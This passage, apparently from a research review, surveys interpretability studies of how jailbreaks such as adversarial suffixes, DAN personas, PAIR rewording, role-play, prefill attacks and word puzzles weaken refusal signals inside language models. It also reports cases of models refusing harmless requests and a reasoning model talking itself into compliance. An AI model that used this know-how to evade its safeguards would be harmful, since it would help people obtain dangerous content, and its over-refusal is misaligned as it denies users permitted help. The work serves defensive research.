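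*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, connects the shift to attention sinks, a known feature of transformers. These are tokens, such as punctuation marks or the marker at the start of a text, that attract far more attention than others. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks as well, and weakening their influence reduced attack success by up to 84%.

These results suggest that the attention shift is not just a side effect. But they only partly satisfy the restoration test, because the interventions change attention or limit the suffix's influence instead of restoring the refusal signal. Good scores on ordinary prompts also do not show that the model would still answer a harmless question with the same suffix attached.

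### Does the suffix distract or oppose?

In the made-up example, the suffix added nothing to the head's output and weakened the refusal signal only by taking up attention. A suffix could also add information that makes refusal less likely, and blocking its influence would remove both effects at once.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, offer some evidence for active opposition. They studied Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B under several kinds of attack, including GCG suffixes. Of about 10,000 attempts, they kept only those in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They then estimated how much each attention head up to the middle layers contributed to the refusal direction, including its indirect effect through later heads.

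Only 20 of 480 heads in Llama-2 and 21 of 416 in Llama-3 contributed less to the refusal signal under attack, and a similar number contributed more. The contribution from the original request's tokens looked similar in both groups. The difference came from the tokens the attack added. In the heads that contributed less, these tokens' typical contribution was about 1.5 standard deviations below the average on harmless requests.

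If the added text merely distracted a head, the head's contribution should drift back towards its level on harmless requests. That last figure is well below that level, which suggests that the added text was opposing refusal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* supports this reading, since it traces the effect of sink tokens to changes along the refusal direction that build up from layer to layer. Distraction and opposition can occur together, and because Yin and colleagues pooled different attacks, their figures do not show how much of each a suffix causes.

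It is also unclear where the failure begins. More than 60% of the weakened heads in the two Llama models were in the first four layers, whereas the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B were in layers 10 to 14. The studies used different models and different measurements, and Arditi and colleagues counted only what a head writes directly to the refusal direction. The early and later heads might be successive stages of one failure, but neither study traces a path between them.

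### Lowering the signal without a suffix

Directional ablation imitates a suffix poorly because it also removes the refusal direction at the request's own tokens, where a suffix cannot change the activations. An experiment that matched the suffix's effect in Qwen 1.8B would lower the refusal signal to the level of harmless requests only at the tokens after the request.

Yin and colleagues come closer to this because they intervened on selected heads at the end of the instruction. Weakening a small set of the affected heads made both models answer most of the plain harmful requests they had refused, while weakening random heads did so far less often. They conclude that losing these heads' contribution is sufficient for a jailbreak, but they don't claim that real attacks always work this way. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that certain suffix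 tokens affect refusal features much as suppressing harm features does. These results partly meet the lowering test, but it is still uncertain whether a drop as small as the one a typical successful suffix causes would be enough by itself to cause a jailbreak.

The explanation generalizes well across suffix attacks. The drop in the refusal signal predicted whether a suffix would work on requests it was not made for, and researchers have found the attention shift in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. But these are open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of the suffixes came from GCG.

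Hu and colleagues also found that attention to the request fell under two other kinds of jailbreak. AutoDAN surrounds the request with an optimised template, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example exchanges before it. To control for length, they replaced part of the added text with identical placeholders, and found that attention to the request fell as they restored more of the real text. This is a weak control, since almost any varied text might draw more attention than repeated placeholders. Text that comes before a request can also change the activations on the request itself, so the loss of attention need not have the same cause as it does with adversarial suffixes.

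## When a model recognises harm but does not refuse

A fall in a safety signal can mean that a model no longer represents a request as harmful, or that it still does but this no longer leads to a refusal. Both count as suppression and can lead to a harmful answer, but only in the second case could a monitor still detect from the model's activations that the request is harmful.

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using the refusal direction alone, because it may reflect harm, refusal or both. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak and harmless requests that it refused. For example, Llama-3 8B refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy.

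### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues first tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on prompts without the post-instruction tokens, the fixed template text between the request and the reply. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The requests had not changed, so the template tokens seem to help produce the refusal. This evidence is only suggestive, because a prompt without its usual template is also unlike anything in the models' safety training.

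They then averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of answered harmless ones. They scored every other request by its cosine similarity with the harmful average minus its cosine similarity with the harmless average. A request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5, for instance, would score +0.2, meaning it is closer to the harmful average. They calculated this score at the last token of the instruction (the user's text) and again at the last post-instruction token.

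| Request | End of instruction | Last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Nearer the harmful requests | Nearer the answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer the harmless requests | Nearer the refused requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful, whether or not the model refused them, while activations at the last template token mostly grouped requests by whether the model refused. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the end of the instruction grouped both kinds of request by harm in all three models.

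The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers also searched a third set, SORRY-Bench, for harmful requests that the models answered. These requests may have been milder than the refused ones or about different subjects, which could exaggerate the shift at the template tokens. But those differences would not explain why the answered requests still looked harmful at the end of the instruction.

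Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at each of the two tokens to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama-2, the average cosine between the two was only about 0.1. For comparison, refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and answered requests had an average of −0.14. The low cosine between the two directions is not conclusive, because directions computed at different tokens might differ even if they represented the same thing.

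Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal is not always enough to trigger a refusal.

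### The reply inversion task

Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals cannot show whether the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that recognises harm should reply agreeably. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical way to start a compliant answer, while "No" resembles a refusal.

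| Change to the activations | Plain harmless request | Harmless request with the added question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refuses more often | Mostly stays at "No" |

When a request was harmful, Qwen2 normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as if the request had become harmless, while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

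When the refusal direction was subtracted on a harmless request, the model tended to answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request was harmful. If that direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards or away from declining, largely regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings of the question and on Llama-3.

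The comparison has a weakness, which the researchers describe in an appendix. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, so that it would affect the request alone. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the tokens, including the template. The two interventions therefore differ in position as well as direction. Steering every token towards refusal might make the model answer "No" even if its assessment of harm had also changed. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm intact.

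The task also suggests another explanation for Gemma 7B's claim that information about yoga could be dangerous. Adding the refusal direction may have caused only the refusal, and the model may then have given the kind of reason that usually accompanies one.

The harmfulness direction also seems to vary more by type of harm than the refusal direction does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted this harmfulness direction from requests involving hate, harassment and violence, Qwen2 answered "No" to all of them in the inversion task. It answered "No" to only 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, and to 52% when they subtracted an average over all categories. A single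 harmfulness direction may therefore miss some kinds of harm, so a low reading does not prove that the model has failed to recognise harm.

### Which signal each jailbreak lowers

Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, persuasion, and templates that place the request inside a prepared text such as a character description. They averaged each prompt's scores over all layers. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. Some persuasion prompts pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

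The difference is clearest in the results for Latent Guard, the paper's detector based on the harmfulness score. Depending on the model, it still classified 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks as harmful, but only 42% to 75% of successful persuasion attacks. Its detection rate varied more for templates. It caught all of the successful ones on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, so templates do not leave the harm signal intact on every model.

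When a suffix follows the request, the last token of the user's text belongs to the suffix, so the sign of harm at that token must have carried over from the request. The suffix result therefore does not follow trivially from how transformers work.

Persuasion is harder to interpret because it rewrites the request. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a demand for a plan to break into a government database becomes an exercise about preventing such attacks. The new request may actually be less harmful, in which case a lower harmfulness score would be partly correct.

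These results help to reconcile the suppression that Arditi and colleagues measured with the 2023 finding by Zou and others that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both can be true if suffixes mainly affect refusal. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhao and colleagues did not repeat either experiment and the studies used different methods.

The same reasoning casts doubt on some earlier reports that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful to the model. Ball and colleagues, for example, measured harmfulness at the tag that closes the instruction, which is a template token. If template tokens mainly reflect refusal, the drop they found may have been in refusal rather than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern about research at template tokens in general, since jailbroken and harmless requests may look alike there only because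 the model is about to answer both.

The harm signal can also persist after the model's weights change. Zhao and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests, using 50 to 400 examples. The models then answered harmful requests they had not been trained on, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed.

All three models had seven or eight billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They expect that models may also represent harm and refusal in other ways, and may mix the two in places.

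### From harm features to refusal features

If harm and refusal are separate signals, the harm signal must normally influence the refusal signal somehow. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* examines this influence in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that mattered most to refusal in each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the others, which varied by category, harm features.

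They then reversed the harm features, multiplying their activity by −3, and measured the refusal features on the closing template tokens. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced them by only 5% and 19%, respectively. The model also became much less likely to begin its reply with "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

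In another test, the researchers held the refusal features at their original values while reversing the harm features. This did little to make Llama comply, as expected if the harm features influence its reply mainly through the refusal features. It had more effect on Gemma, where the harm features may also influence refusal directly.

To test how jailbreaks affect these features, the researchers used WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless. They had GPT-4o rewrite these prompts to make the harm explicit, and kept only the prompts whose explicit version the model refused. The table shows how much less each group of features activated on the disguised version than on the explicit one.

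| Model | Features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

This version of the comparison test is fair because the successful and failed prompts used the same kind of jailbreak. Refusal features fell about four times as far in the successful prompts. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed, so the model seems to have recognised the harm but not refused. In Gemma, both sets of features fell substantially, although most of the fall in the harm features occurred at the final template tokens.

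The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less well supported than the study's measurements. The researchers assigned them by checking which features recurred across categories, so a feature that represented harm in general would count as a refusal feature. They also searched only the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so they could easily have missed a harm signal like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Llama-2, which was almost perpendicular to that model's refusal direction. The study gives good evidence that subject-specific features feed into general ones, but it does not measure everything these models represent about harm.

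GCG suffixes did not work on either model, so the researchers used suffixes with readable words such as "fictional". These lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

### Persona, rewriting and code

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly proposed a training method for tying harm and refusal together, but they also measured both signals under three other jailbreaks. DAN asks the model to adopt a persona with no restrictions. PAIR uses another language model to reword a request repeatedly until it gets an answer. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the post-instruction tokens. On Llama-3.1 8B, each jailbreak produced a different pattern in the two signals.

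| Successful jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewording) | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack (code) | Near harmless level | Near harmless level |

DAN fits the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found for templates. CodeAttack looks like mismatched generalisation, since the model's activations show little sign of harm until it starts writing its answer.

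PAIR is harder to explain than the other attacks. Its prompts had a negative harmfulness signal, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw in some persuasion prompts. But Zhao and colleagues also found that activations at the last template token reflected whether the model would refuse, and the PAIR prompts had an active refusal signal even though the model answered them. This is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that harm features drive refusal features, since refusal was active without the harm signal. Chua and colleagues write in their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurements of PAIR on Llama do not support this.

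One possible explanation is that the harmfulness direction partly reflects writing style. Chua and colleagues computed it from 300 AdvBench requests, which are blunt instructions, and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. PAIR's reworded requests scored as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts, and the effect was among the strongest in the first few layers, where a model has done little processing. They attribute the effect to the rewording, which makes requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Such rewording could change a prompt's style as much as the model's assessment of its purpose.

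The similarity between the two directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, they were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, where Chua and colleagues took their main measurements. Zhao and colleagues, however, could steer Llama-3 8B best at layers 9 and 11. The clearest separation may therefore appear after the layers that most influence refusal. Still, Chua and colleagues found similar patterns for each attack across a range of layers, so the choice of layer 27 alone does not explain those patterns.

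The split was also less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. Successful DAN and PAIR prompts produced moderate to high readings on both signals, which is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the suppression explanation. DAN's readings were closer to those of plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack again looked harmless. Chua and colleagues did not include adversarial suffixes, so they did not test Zhao and colleagues' result for those.

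### How role-play weakens the link

When a jailbreak succeeds but leaves the harm signal in place, the link from harm to refusal has failed somewhere. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, investigated where it fails in role-play jailbreaks. They wrote four role-play prompts and tested them with 920 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set, but at most 10.4% on average with role-play.

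For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They averaged the activations of each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a contrast r for plain requests and a contrast δ for the same requests inside the role-play. They then calculated how much of the original contrast remained:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction. For example, if r were (2, 0, 2) and δ were (1, 1, 0), ρ would be 2/8, or 0.25.

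They calculated this over the request's tokens and again over the first tokens of the model's reply. The table gives AdvBench results from the last quarter of the layers, for requests that the model had refused when they were asked plainly. Qwen3 is missing because role-play removed all its refusals, which left no failed jailbreaks for comparison.

| Model | Role-play outcome | Contrast left at the request | Contrast left at the start of the reply |
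|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | No longer refused | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Still refused | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No longer refused | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Still refused | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No longer refused | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Still refused | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The contrast at the request was about the same whether or not the jailbreak worked, so a loss of contrast there cannot explain why some jailbreaks succeed. At the start of the reply, the contrast was two to three times as strong when the model refused as when it complied. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link from harm to refusal the "safety relay" and describe this pattern as its attenuation. The gap persisted when they used a common reference for successful and failed jailbreaks and excluded role-play prompts with very few remaining refusals.

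Even when the models still refused, less than a third of the original contrast remained at the start of the reply, so a model can refuse despite a large drop. Whether it refuses seems to depend on how far the signal falls, and perhaps on what else the prompt adds.

Some of the difference between the two positions follows from the architecture, because the instructions at the end of a role-play prompt can affect only the later position. The original comparison also removed the system prompt from the role-play versions in three of the four models, but Gemma, which had no system prompt in either version, showed the same pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues say the measurements alone do not identify a failure to pass on information.

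### Restoring the role-play signals

The researchers divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. Without role-play, three of the models answered an average of 13.9% of harmful requests. Adding one part alone raised this to between 17.7% and 26.4%, while adding all three raised it to 80.2%, so the effect of each part depended strongly on the others.

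The researchers first tried to restore the lost contrast at the start of the reply. At the best settings, this brought back refusals on every request in some groups. But the result does not meet the restoration test, because those settings added 1.5 to 3 times the amount that role-play had removed. The researchers also calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on, and they treat this experiment as exploratory. On Qwen3, the correction restored nearly all refusals of AdvBench requests under one role-play prompt and almost none under another.

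A more precise experiment on Llama-3.1 8B used activation patching. The researchers ran each request with and without one part of the role-play, then copied the outputs of selected components from the run without that part into the run with it. This avoids overshooting, because the model itself produced the copied values for the same request. They chose the components using one group of requests and tested them on 258 others.

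| Part of the role-play | Component replaced | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Attention heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15 | 56.2 points |
| Closing instructions | MLP in layer 10 | 33.3 points |
| Closing instructions | Attention heads 4, 13 and 22 in layer 12 | 29.5 points |

Replacing random groups of heads did not have comparable effects. The opposite experiment, which copied outputs from the run with the added part into the run without it, had much weaker effects. The scenario heads raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, the MLP by 10.9 and the heads for the closing instructions by 1.2. Restoring these components can therefore prevent many harmful answers, but changing them alone does not reproduce most of the jailbreak's effect. The test was also not fully independent of the researchers' earlier analyses, which had included at least 230 of the 258 requests.

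What the components compute is unclear. The researchers suspected that the three scenario heads distinguish instructions to act out a scenario from instructions to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs between these two kinds of prompt changed how often the model complied, but so did copying them between two differently worded instructions to analyse. The researchers also could not trace a path from the components to later ones. They conclude that the components influence refusal, but not that they carry the harm signal to it.

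A simpler intervention, tested on all four models, shifted the activations at the start of the reply towards their average when one part of the role-play was missing from the prompt. In prompts with the closing instructions but no persona, using this method to undo the effect of the scenario reduced harmful answers by 54.5 points on Llama and 71.7 on Gemma. But it also increased refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

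## Jailbreaks that act on the start of the reply

A language model continues from its own words, so the start of a reply constrains the rest. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) writes the probability of the next token as

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at step t of the reply. The formula stays the same when an attacker prefills the first few tokens, because the model processes the attacker's words just as it would its own. Safety training often makes refusal phrases very likely immediately after a harmful request, but they become much less likely once an agreeable opening stands in that place.

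A prefill comes after the whole prompt, so it doesn't change any of the prompt's activations, including those at the closing template tokens. The model may still assign a high probability to a refusal at the last template token, but the attacker's text replaces the token the model would have generated. If a prefill suppresses a safety signal, it must do so within the reply.

### Restoring the harm signal after a prefill

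In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, independent researcher Alex Kwon looked for the point at which refusal fails. The main experiments used four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, starting the reply with an agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt scored each request, with 1 meaning harmful. The harmful requests that the models answered had average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 across the four models. Harmless requests averaged 0.055 in the Qwen model.

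These scores show that the models registered the harm, but not that the signal withstood the attack, because, as Kwon points out, the prefill could not have changed the activations that the probe read. When the attack was weaker, the strength of the signal was still related to whether the model refused. With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the probe scored a refused request above an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

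Kwon then added the harm direction to different parts of the reply, counting the prefill and the next 18 tokens as the whole.

| Where the harm direction was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half, including the prefill | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |

Adding the direction to the first half of the reply therefore has as much effect as adding it to the whole reply. But adding it only to tokens the model generated itself restored at most 3% of refusals. The direction had to be added to the prefill, and also adding it to the next few tokens made it more effective.

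Some of the restored refusals came from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of direction. In a related test, adding the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while adding random directions of the same size restored 14% on average and up to 60% in individual cases. The harm direction is therefore only a partial remedy, and when Kwon added it to the prompt as well as the reply, the model also refused 40% of harmless requests.

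A broader intervention worked better. Kwon averaged the early-reply activations separately for runs in which the model refused and runs with the prefill, then added the difference between the two averages to new prefilled runs. This restored 74% of refusals on requests not used to calculate the difference, while a random change of the same size restored none. However, the model was already writing a refusal in the runs where it refused, so the difference may represent the act of writing one as well as any safety signal that the prefill had weakened.

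### Ordinary continuation or suppression?

To test whether the prefill works by suppressing a safety mechanism, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention elsewhere in the prompt. The comparison included base models, which have no trained refusal mechanism to suppress. The table gives the share of replies with harmful content.

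| Model | No attention blocked | Attention to the prefill blocked | Attention elsewhere blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content by similar amounts in the chat and base models. Kwon concludes that the prefill keeps the harmful reply going mainly through ordinary continuation, the process by which any language model extends a text. Safety training mostly affects what happens when that process is disrupted. In the chat model, blocking raised refusals from 3% to 24%, and about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words as in the base model.

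The study also shows how ordinary continuation can look like suppression. At the start of the reply, the activation's projection onto the harm probe's direction was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 with the prefill. It fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon started the reply to the same harmful requests with an unrelated, harmless phrase. The measurement seems to depend heavily on the words at that position, so a fall during the reply is weak evidence of suppression unless researchers also test different wording.

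The evidence for ordinary continuation is good for the models tested. Kwon preregistered the attention experiment and reports several earlier claims that failed their controls. But this is one person's work, the full set of interventions covers only two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and most of the harmful requests came from AdvBench. The prefill was weaker on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, which still refused 24% of requests, and blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in that model. The base models show that continuation alone can sustain a harmful reply, but a larger model with heavier safety training may also suppress a safety signal.

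### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a closely related attack on Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The attack takes wording that invites an answer and moves it from the user's turn to the start of the model's turn. Because the wording stays the same, the attack can be used to study the effect of its position.

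The researchers used a form of activation patching to find the attention heads that most affected the output. The paper is inconsistent about the direction in which activations were copied, but the researchers also ran a more direct test, switching off the selected heads one at a time during the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common. They then multiplied the output of three heads of each kind by five. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-2.

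| Test set | Heads unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on attack success, so some change in these directions was likely. The size of the changes still shows that a few heads can strongly influence the outcome. However, Kwon switched off each head in Qwen2.5 1.5B in turn and found that no single removal reduced refusals of plain harmful requests. The results may differ because a single head matters only when a jailbreak has already brought refusal and compliance close to balance.

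Deng and colleagues describe the jailbreak as a competition between the tendency to continue text and the safety behaviour learned in training. In such a competition, a jailbreak can succeed without weakening the safety signal. Suppose that safety heads push towards refusal with a strength of 3 and continuation heads push towards an answer with a strength of 2. If the jailbreak raises the strength of the continuation heads to 5, the model complies even though the safety heads are still at 3. These experiments show that changing either group of heads can affect the result, but they do not show which group the jailbreak changes.

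The safety heads also seem to have different functions in the two models. In the reply inversion task, a model should answer agreeably if a request is harmful. Switching off Llama-2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so the heads seem to help it recognise harm. Switching off Qwen's safety heads changed nothing, but multiplying their output by five reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, which count as wrong answers in this task.

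### Safety signals that return during the reply

Persona, rewording and code jailbreaks change the prompt, so they can weaken safety signals before the reply starts. Chua and colleagues also measured those signals after Llama-3.1 8B began to reply. They computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. They found the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies produced by removing the model's original refusal direction.

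Under the persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals became strong during the reply, even though each jailbreak had suppressed one of them in the prompt. Under the code jailbreak, both signals were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, and that under the persona and rewording jailbreaks the refusal signal comes too late to change the reply.

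The return of the harmfulness signal is not very surprising, because the direction came from harmful replies. A high score may mean only that the text is harmful. The refusal signal is more informative. It was active while the model continued to comply, so a strong refusal signal is not always enough to produce a refusal.

The claim about timing needs more evidence. The researchers reported the signals at the token where they peaked for each type of prompt, but did not test whether an earlier signal would have stopped the reply. The prefill study partly supports the claim, because adding the harm direction in the second half of a reply had little effect. But that experiment used a different attack on a much smaller model.

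### A late refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They used a method related to sparse autoencoders to identify interpretable features and estimate how these influenced each word of the reply. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. The model solved the puzzle, began to answer, then refused in its next sentence. In an informal follow-up, *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, Chen and Lindsey describe this as partial compliance.

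When the user asked directly, features for the weapon and for making things activated features for dangerous requests, which led to a refusal. In the jailbroken version, the model assembled the weapon's name from separate pieces in its output, without first representing the whole word internally. At that stage, the harm signal had not formed, so the model did not have to override it.

Even after the name appeared, the two most plausible harm-related features reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak strength on the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request to make it. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at the point where its name appeared. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely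 outcome. However, the intervention used ten times the level the feature reached later, so a normal level might not have been enough.

As the model continued its reply, features for making the weapon became about 80% as strong as they were when the request was made plainly. Even so, the model had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal at that point, because finishing the sentence was more grammatical and more consistent with the words already written. At the end of the sentence, features for starting a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests, and the model refused.

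So a safety signal that arrives late can still change a reply, at least when the text reaches a natural break. The Haiku case also combines two kinds of failure, since the model did not register the request at first and kept writing once it had. This is only one prompt, though, and Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens in the model. The tracing could not fully explain why the refusal features stayed weak, partly because it did not account for how attention works in the model.

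### When a model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them more text to continue from. This text can lead them towards compliance, though writing it could also give them time to notice harm. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests with thinking switched on and off. Thinking increased the share of harmful answers at every model size tested, and the increase was largest in the largest model.

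In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, then applied it to each token of this thinking. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the thinking. The researchers call this drop a refusal cliff. Models with stronger safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

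The fixed tokens alone do not explain the cliff in the refusal score, because it did not occur on harmless requests that ended with the same tokens. The researchers traced it to a small number of attention heads that lowered the score. With all heads active, the two main models, both trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to about a third of the JailbreakBench requests. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

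This is better evidence of a damaging loss than the probe readings alone, since changing the heads changed the replies. But it is unclear whether the models were on course to refuse until the last moment. The probe's training examples differed in harmfulness as well as refusal, so the high readings during thinking may mainly have reflected recognition of harm. The later drop would then show that this recognition was not leading to a refusal. The researchers also warn that switching off heads can affect unrelated abilities, and that other parts of a model may compensate for the missing heads.

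Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a probe on the first thinking token could already predict whether the model would refuse, which is another reason to doubt that the decision changes at the last minute. They tested models from the GPT-OSS, Phi, OLMo and Qwen families, so the result may not apply to the models with the clearest cliffs. If it does, the cliff would mark the point at which a different probe can detect a decision made earlier.

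A decision that is predictable at the start can still depend on the text that follows. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this by steering a model away from refusal. The model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Treatment of the written reasoning | Refusals reversed by steering |
|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 39% |
| Removed | 70% |
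| Written again during steering | 94% |

The new reasoning kept 48% of the last effect after the researchers switched off the steering. The written reasoning therefore accounted for part of the decision, and changing the activations alone did not fully cancel a refusal that the model had already argued for in writing.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also found that a model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses. For some prompts, the outcome varied widely when the model wrote new reasoning each time, but hardly at all when it answered repeatedly from the same reasoning.

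The harm signal can also fall during the model's thinking. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked it sentence by sentence in s1.1-7B, a model further trained on harmless reasoning tasks. After sentences that the model, rather than an attacker, had written to justify helping, the harm signal fell and a signal linked to compliance rose. The fall resembles suppression, but it may partly be a response to the new argument, since a request can look less harmful once the thinking includes an innocent reason for it.

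## Whether one mechanism explains all jailbreaks

Suffixes, role-play and prefills seem to act at different points between the request and the reply. Some of this variety may arise because the studies used different models, requests and measurements. Testing for a common mechanism requires comparing many kinds of jailbreak in the same model with the same method. Ball and colleagues did this with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and concluded that even very dissimilar types partly share a mechanism.

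### Stopping one jailbreak with another's vector

For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector, the difference in mean activations between the jailbroken and plain versions of 282 requests. The average cosine similarity between vectors for different types ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

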